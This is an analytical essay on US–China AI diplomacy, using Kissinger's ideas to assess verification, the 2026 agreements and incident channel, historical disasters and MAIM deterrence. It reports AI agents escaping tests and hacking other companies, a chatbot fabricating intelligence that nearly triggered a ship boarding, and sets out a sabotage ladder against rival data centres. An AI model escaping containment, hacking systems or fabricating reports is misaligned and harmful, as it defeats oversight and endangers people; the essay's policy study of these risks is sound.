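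Counting the chips still does not show what they are computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods for checking this, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually combine these to check large-scale AI work without exposing its secrets, but some of the devices do not exist yet. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) mentions a simpler arrangement, in which data centres send records of their activity to an umpire like the IAEA. It also says the two countries have 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, which would keep the number of sites manageable.

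Counting chips is useful if the fear is that one country will secretly train a far more capable model than anyone else has. It is a poor guide to the danger in the Taiwan example, because software that directs drones against a fleet may need only a few chips, and a finished model takes far less computing power to run than to train. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, so any fixed limit would become less restrictive. Kissinger and Allison were right that AI is harder to verify than missiles, but they understated how much of it depends on large, visible machinery.

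### From San Francisco to Busan, 2023–2025

Kissinger, then 100, flew to Beijing in July 2023 as a private citizen. He met Xi and the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had recently refused to meet his American counterpart. The published accounts cover US–China relations in general and include no announcement on AI.

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would talk about the risks of advanced AI. Kissinger and Allison had called for something close to this in an essay a month earlier. But officials were already preparing the meeting when the essay appeared, so the timing is not evidence that Kissinger, who died two weeks after the meeting, brought about the agreement.

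The governments' first talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent senior security officials and technical experts. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its export controls on advanced chips. The United States had imposed these controls in 2022 to slow China's progress in AI.

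Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit on the military use of AI that the two presidents had jointly accepted. It required little of them, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch missiles by itself, and neither can inspect the other's command system. It also does not cover an AI that only advises, such as a warning system that gives a president a false alarm of an attack.

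President Donald Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. They agreed to "work together" on AI but set up no talks.

### The agreements of 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, judged the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

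The details came in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both texts provide for a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use this term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout.

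The channel's purpose is the vaguest part. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, made the same complaint in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) and added that China had not clearly named anyone to answer the American calls. He wrote that Beijing insists on reciprocity because it does not want Washington alone to define a serious threat. Leaving this open would be dangerous in the Taiwan example, because a Chinese officer whose radar has just failed would have to admit the failure to the country he suspects of causing it.

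Wang also described an incident in which such a channel might have helped. CNN had reported on 18 September that, during the conflict with Iran that spring, American special operations analysts used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the operation called off. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

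Wang thinks the incident led to the channel, because negotiators met in New York two days after CNN's report and the governments announced the channel within a week. The dates are weaker evidence than he suggests, because the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had already relayed news of the planned talks in July, although American officials presumably knew about the ship long before the public did.

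The two sides also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The arrangements are close to Kissinger's idea of advisers who keep talking between summits.

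*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the dialogue, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". An agreement that covered only major actions would still allow the automatic defences that could start a war in the Taiwan example.

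Only the American side has described this agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, though both governments had promised one by the end of the month.

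Human involvement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. People were involved at every stage of the operation against the cargo ship, and several of them believed the machine's output, although one did not.

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, more often than Kissinger asked, and a fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. They have been friendly about Taiwan in public. Xinhua reported that Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on the island and that Trump said he did not support its independence. The arrangement for advisers follows Kissinger's plan less closely, since Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, negotiate AI alongside tariffs. The governments have promised to discuss how they test models, but they have not announced the first of Kissinger's baby steps, an exchange about new military capabilities.

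### Distrust on both sides

Chinese officials have asked for cooperation on AI safety for years. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026 that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even to slow it down.

Some Americans do not believe such statements. In *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, The Economist quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, as saying that Chinese leaders voice these concerns "to make the Americans look bad". American diplomats recall that Beijing broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Chinese laboratories have also published less about their safeguards than American ones, though they may lack the time and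 money for testing. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that suspicion is reasonable where nobody can inspect. But suspicion is a poor reason to refuse an incident channel, because a government that uses the channel to warn of its own runaway software is protecting itself, whatever it thinks of the other side.

Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. They remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century, and fear that a limit on AI would fix their country in second place. China gives a similar reason for staying out of three-way talks on cutting nuclear arsenals, saying that its own is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on the same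 day as the bilateral talks, they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Soviet Union behaved in much the same way. It rejected the American plan of 1946, when it had no bomb, and accepted limits on launchers in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. If China follows that pattern, it will negotiate more seriously as its AI improves. Wang Zhiyuan believes the gap has almost closed. He cites a ranking based on users' blind comparisons of two models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which means users prefer its answer about 55 per cent of the time. The ranking measures how much people like a chatbot's replies, so it is weak evidence about military software or the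 supply of chips.

Parity would ease Chinese fears but not American ones. Bessent told The Wall Street Journal in April that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", and he still describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. As long as Washington believes its lead keeps it safe, Beijing will suspect that any proposed limit is meant to protect that lead.

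The dispute over chips no longer stops the two sides from meeting. In September the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept export controls off the agenda, and the Chinese still came, even though American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The two sides have kept talking by leaving out hardware, but hardware is the easiest part of AI to verify, and a Chinese government that expects new restrictions has good reason not to disclose how many chips it has.

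### Two countries or many

Kissinger and Allison began with the United States and China because they thought only those two countries could train the most sophisticated models. China officially holds that the United Nations should be the main forum. After the September agreement, a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, whether Beijing had now accepted the narrower American approach. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that he repeated the case for the United Nations and added that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly. Beijing has also been building support elsewhere, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as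 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Two governments can agree faster than 190, and speed was one of Kissinger's main concerns. But other countries have reason to dislike rules the two strongest powers write for themselves. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said of the three-way declaration in Shenzhen that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". A bilateral agreement would also leave out people who matter to its success, including everyone who has already downloaded a strong Chinese model. An inspector who wanted a complete count of the most advanced chips would need records from the Netherlands, which supplies the machines that make them, and from Taiwan, where most of them are made.

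## Peace by catastrophe: whether disaster teaches states to cooperate

Kissinger did not spell out how a catastrophe would bring peace, but his historical examples suggest a mechanism. A disaster shows leaders how much harm their rivalry can do. It discredits the policies that led to it and often removes the people who made them from power, so their successors can change course without admitting a mistake. It also makes limits easier to defend at home, because people who would once have called a compromise weak have seen what can happen without one.

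A peace treaty signed after a war does not prove that disaster teaches states to cooperate, since almost every war ends in a settlement of some kind. The claim holds only if the suffering led states to accept terms they would otherwise have refused, and to keep to them as the memory faded.

Kissinger tended to assume that limits would come whether or not a disaster came first. In 2022 he told Roberts, in *‘There are three possible outcomes to this war’*, that countries with advanced technology would have to restrict weapons that choose their own targets. The only question, he said, was "will it happen after some disaster or before it?"

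### The wars Kissinger cited

Kissinger told The Economist that the present resembled the period after the invention of printing, when a new technology upset an established view of the world. The wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries followed. He said these wars killed a third of Central Europe's population, and that sovereignty and international law emerged as a rallying concept only after that.

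He overstated both points. The historian Peter Wilson estimates that the Thirty Years War (1618–48) reduced the population of the Holy Roman Empire by 15 to 20 per cent, which is still a heavier proportional loss than the Soviet Union suffered in the Second World War. Jean Bodin had published a theory of sovereignty in 1576, and Hugo Grotius published his major work on the law of war in 1625, 23 years before the fighting ended. The international relations scholar Andreas Osiander has argued that later writers read the doctrine of sovereignty into the peace treaties of 1648. The treaties did secure a more practical agreement between Catholics and Protestants in the Empire's assembly to settle religious disputes by negotiation, so that neither side could outvote the other.

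The Napoleonic Wars are better evidence. In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), the historian Paul Schroeder argued that by 1815 Europe's statesmen had changed how they thought. A generation of failed coalitions and broken treaties had taught them that seizing territory to preserve the balance of power only led to more war. Europe then avoided a war among all the great powers for 99 years. But the statesmen had learned slowly. France had been at war with its neighbours, with few breaks, since 1792.

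### The failure to stop in 1916

Kissinger also gave a counterexample from 1916. Private talk of what he called "peace without victory" gave way to Verdun and the Somme, he said, because both sides still thought they might win.

Kissinger's chronology is loose. Verdun began in February 1916, and "peace without victory" is President Woodrow Wilson's phrase from January 1917. Philip Zelikow, in *The Road Less Traveled* (2021), places the most promising secret diplomacy between August 1916 and early 1917, when the Somme offensive was already under way or over. Kissinger also said that the two offensives killed between one and a half and two million people, but that is closer to the total of dead, wounded and missing, of whom perhaps 600,000 died.

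With the corrected dates, the example counts more strongly against the idea that disaster teaches states to cooperate. The governments could have learned from both battles, but they fought for almost two more years. A leader who has asked for enormous sacrifices needs a result that seems to justify them, and a compromise suggests that the dead died for nothing. In a war over Taiwan, an American president could be in that position on the day a Chinese missile sank an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people on board. States probably learn most from a catastrophe after it is over and new leaders are in charge.

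### Five cases

The wars Kissinger cites all ended in famous settlements, so they are a favourable sample for the idea that disaster teaches states to cooperate. Adding the First World War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl accident makes the sample broader.

| Case | Harm | Who survived to learn | What they agreed, and how soon | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years War, 1618–48 | The Empire lost 15–20% of its population | Most of the states that fought | Peace of Westphalia, 1648, after about five years of talks during the fighting | The Empire's religious settlement lasted until 1806, but France and the Empire were at war again by 1674 |
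| First World War, 1914–18 | Over 9 million soldiers died, and millions of civilians | The victors; four empires collapsed | League of Nations, within eight months; a ban on using poison gas, 1925 | General war returned in 1939, though European armies mostly kept to the gas ban in battle |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | At least 60 million people died | The victors, and Germany and Japan under occupation | UN Charter, June 1945, before Japan surrendered; a European coal and steel community, 1951 | Western Europe has stayed at peace, but Washington and Moscow were open rivals by 1947 |
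| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Soviet forces shot down one American pilot | Both leaders and both governments | A hotline within eight months; a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten | Both outlived the Soviet Union, but the arms race went on |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 people died within months; UN agencies expected up to 4,000 later deaths | All the governments concerned | Treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and giving help, within five months | Both are still in force |

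The number of deaths in each disaster was a poor guide to the cooperation that followed. Within a year of the two smallest disasters, states reached agreements that lasted, though these required much less of them than the settlements after the great wars. The hotline let the American and Soviet governments avoid the delays of October 1962, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form, but it did not reduce their arsenals. Soviet leaders also concluded from the crisis that they had given way because they were weaker, and they spent the rest of the decade catching up in long-range missiles.

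The Second World War is the hardest case for Kissinger's formula as he applied it to rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union had just defeated Germany together, and more than 20 million Soviet people had died, yet they could not agree on how to control the atomic bomb. The lasting peace was in Western Europe, where American troops and a shared fear of Moscow also helped to maintain it.

The agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl built on earlier work. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, which negotiators turned into a treaty after Chernobyl. The two events seem to have hurried governments into signing agreements that were already partly developed. If so, the patient work Kissinger wanted is useful even if leaders ignore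 it until something goes wrong.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies China's AI, takes a similar view of disasters. Days before the Beijing summit in May 2026, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* quoted him as saying that "you only see real momentum after a tragic accident". His examples were Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

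The record better supports the claim that disasters create "momentum" than the claim that they bring peace. Bhopal involved an American company and the Indian public, so there were no military rivals to reconcile. The Chernobyl treaty requires governments to report serious reactor accidents that could affect other countries, but lets them decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI accident could easily lead to the same division, with strict rules for commercial models that don't cover military ones.

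### Disasters that divide the survivors

A disaster is less likely to bring rivals together if they disagree about who caused it. In 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour and killed more than 260 men. An American naval inquiry blamed a mine, a Spanish inquiry blamed an accident on board, and the two countries were at war within ten weeks of the explosion. A study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover in 1976 concluded that the Spanish had probably been right. After the First World War, Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles held Germany and its allies responsible for the war's damage. Germans of almost every party rejected it, and Hitler exploited their resentment.

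The Covid-19 pandemic is the closest recent test of whether disaster leads the United States and China to cooperate. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Both countries suffered, and both would have gained from finding out how it began. Instead, Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought it to Wuhan. Investigators still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States had already left the negotiations.

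An AI disaster could be just as hard to explain. If software shut down Shanghai's electricity, Chinese investigators would have to work out whether an American agency had attacked, a criminal had misused a published model, or a company had lost control of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) during a test. They might find American code in all three cases. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September would be valuable then, if each believed what the other told it.

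### A disaster nobody survives

Learning from disaster also requires survivors with a government that can still sign an agreement. Kant allowed for a war that leaves only a graveyard, and Kissinger told The Economist that planners in his day expected a nuclear war to kill 110 million people in a week. AI could leave people unable to act on what they had learned, even without a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI systems design their own successors faster than people can supervise them, there may be "only one chance to get this right", because people who had lost control could not go back to a safer version.

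Peace by catastrophe requires a disaster bad enough to change policy but mild enough to leave someone in charge. In 1648 almost any war would have left someone in charge, but nuclear weapons have made that much less certain. Kissinger could accept this, because he urged leaders to act before a disaster rather than wait for one. Still, insight and catastrophe do not lead to the same outcome, and his formula makes catastrophe look safer than it is.

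### Agreement without a disaster

Some governments have acted on a danger before it killed many people. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals together. His examples include infectious disease, nuclear proliferation and the thinning of the ozone layer.

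Ozone protection is the strongest example of states cooperating before a catastrophe. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production of these gases, although no one could identify a person harmed by ozone loss. The negotiators had advantages that AI negotiators lack, because industry was finding substitutes and governments didn't see the gases as a military advantage. Nuclear proliferation is more relevant to AI, but it is a less clear example of cooperation without catastrophe because the diplomats who negotiated the 1968 non-proliferation treaty knew what had happened at Hiroshima.

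The 2024 statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is a small military example of cooperation without a disaster, since no AI accident forced either president to agree. It also shows how slowly leaders move when nothing has gone wrong. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Arab News that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, and China had to be willing to differ from Russia in public.

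### The AI incidents of 2026

Leaders might learn to cooperate from near misses and small accidents, which do less harm than a catastrophe. Several happened in 2026. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests and broke into other companies' systems, and American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of intelligence that a chatbot had made up.

These incidents affected public debate. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) used them to argue that the two countries should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. There is much less evidence that they influenced either government. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported only that officials were watching the case.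 Critics in both parties then attacked the administration's limited response, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*. In Chinese state media, the headline of People's Daily Online's *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026) credits a Chinese AI with helping to bring the situation under control.

The most direct claim that an incident changed a government's mind comes from Bessent. He told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He said this had helped make "the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology" (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Bessent may be right, but he was an American negotiator describing Chinese motives. When he announced the incident-alert proposal in September, he said the reason was greater transparency and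 mentioned no particular incident (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

China's concern also predates the incidents. Beijing introduced a safety framework in 2024 that addressed loss of control and expanded it in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The summer's events did not make Beijing receptive to American warnings either. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and for keeping advanced chips from China. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

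A demonstration of what AI can do may have influenced Washington more than any accident. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) cites unnamed officials who trace the administration's alarm to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. If they are right, officials reacted before the model had done any great harm, which is closer to insight than to catastrophe. Their alarm had limited results. In May the administration was considering compulsory government checks on new models, but in October Bessent told Axios that the checks were still voluntary.

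Near misses can also stay hidden from the public. The operation against the Chinese ship happened in the spring, but the public heard nothing until September, so for months only the people who knew about it could learn from it. CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war", and *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) cites Chinese analysts who said the case made cooperation urgent. But CNN also found American military and intelligence officials pushing AI into nearly every part of their work. They could tell themselves that the system had worked, because a closer review caught the mistake in time.

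### Deterrence as a third possibility

Kissinger's formula leaves out a third possibility, the long armed truce of the Cold War. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include Kissinger's collaborator Schmidt, want something similar for AI, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

A country that tries to build a superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dictate terms to everyone else. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be fairly easy. The rivals could begin by spying, then coerce an insider or send hackers to spoil the training without leaving obvious traces. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. A government that expects this response has little to gain from a dash for superiority,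 so it should hold back.

The threat is meant to counter a temptation that Hendrycks and colleagues consider very strong. Officials who fear coming second in AI might accept a risk of losing control above one in ten. By contrast, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton thought that no one should accept a risk of igniting the atmosphere greater than about three in a million.

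The proposal borrows its safeguards from the Cold War. Just as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences, governments would agree not to bury their data centres too deep to attack. They would build the largest ones far from cities, explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that runs only ordinary chatbots.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but raises the serious objection that threats of sabotage could escalate into war, while sabotage itself would probably delay advanced AI without stopping it for good. The danger grows if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, because governments could then threaten only missile strikes. This could well happen, since developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their security.

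Hendrycks and colleagues recommend quiet sabotage partly because training runs often fail on their own, which helps conceal the attacker's role. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. And once both governments expect hidden sabotage, an ordinary failure in a Chinese data centre may look like an American attack. Under MAD, an attack was easier to recognise, since nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for a software fault. MAIM also requires each side to judge how close its rival is to a breakthrough, and Kissinger's main fear about AI was that neither side could make that judgment.

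Kissinger did not think even nuclear deterrence was secure. He told The Economist that a stable system based on mutually assured destruction was a paradox "which we haven't solved". His remark that the avoidance of nuclear war "was never explicitly negotiated" is odd, because in 1973 he negotiated an agreement with Moscow on preventing nuclear war. The agreement committed both governments to consult urgently if a nuclear conflict seemed likely. He is right, though, that no agreement ended either side's ability to destroy the other.

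A long truce may also owe more to luck than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 75 years is about 47 per cent (0.99^75). If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 93 per cent. Seventy-five years of peace are compatible with either level of risk, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. At 1 per cent a year, a nuclear war in the next 75 years is slightly more likely than not.

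However, even a risky truce gives leaders time. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in November 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The Chernobyl disaster followed five months later, and Gorbachev said it had opened his eyes. In 1987 the two men agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let inspectors verify the destruction. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.
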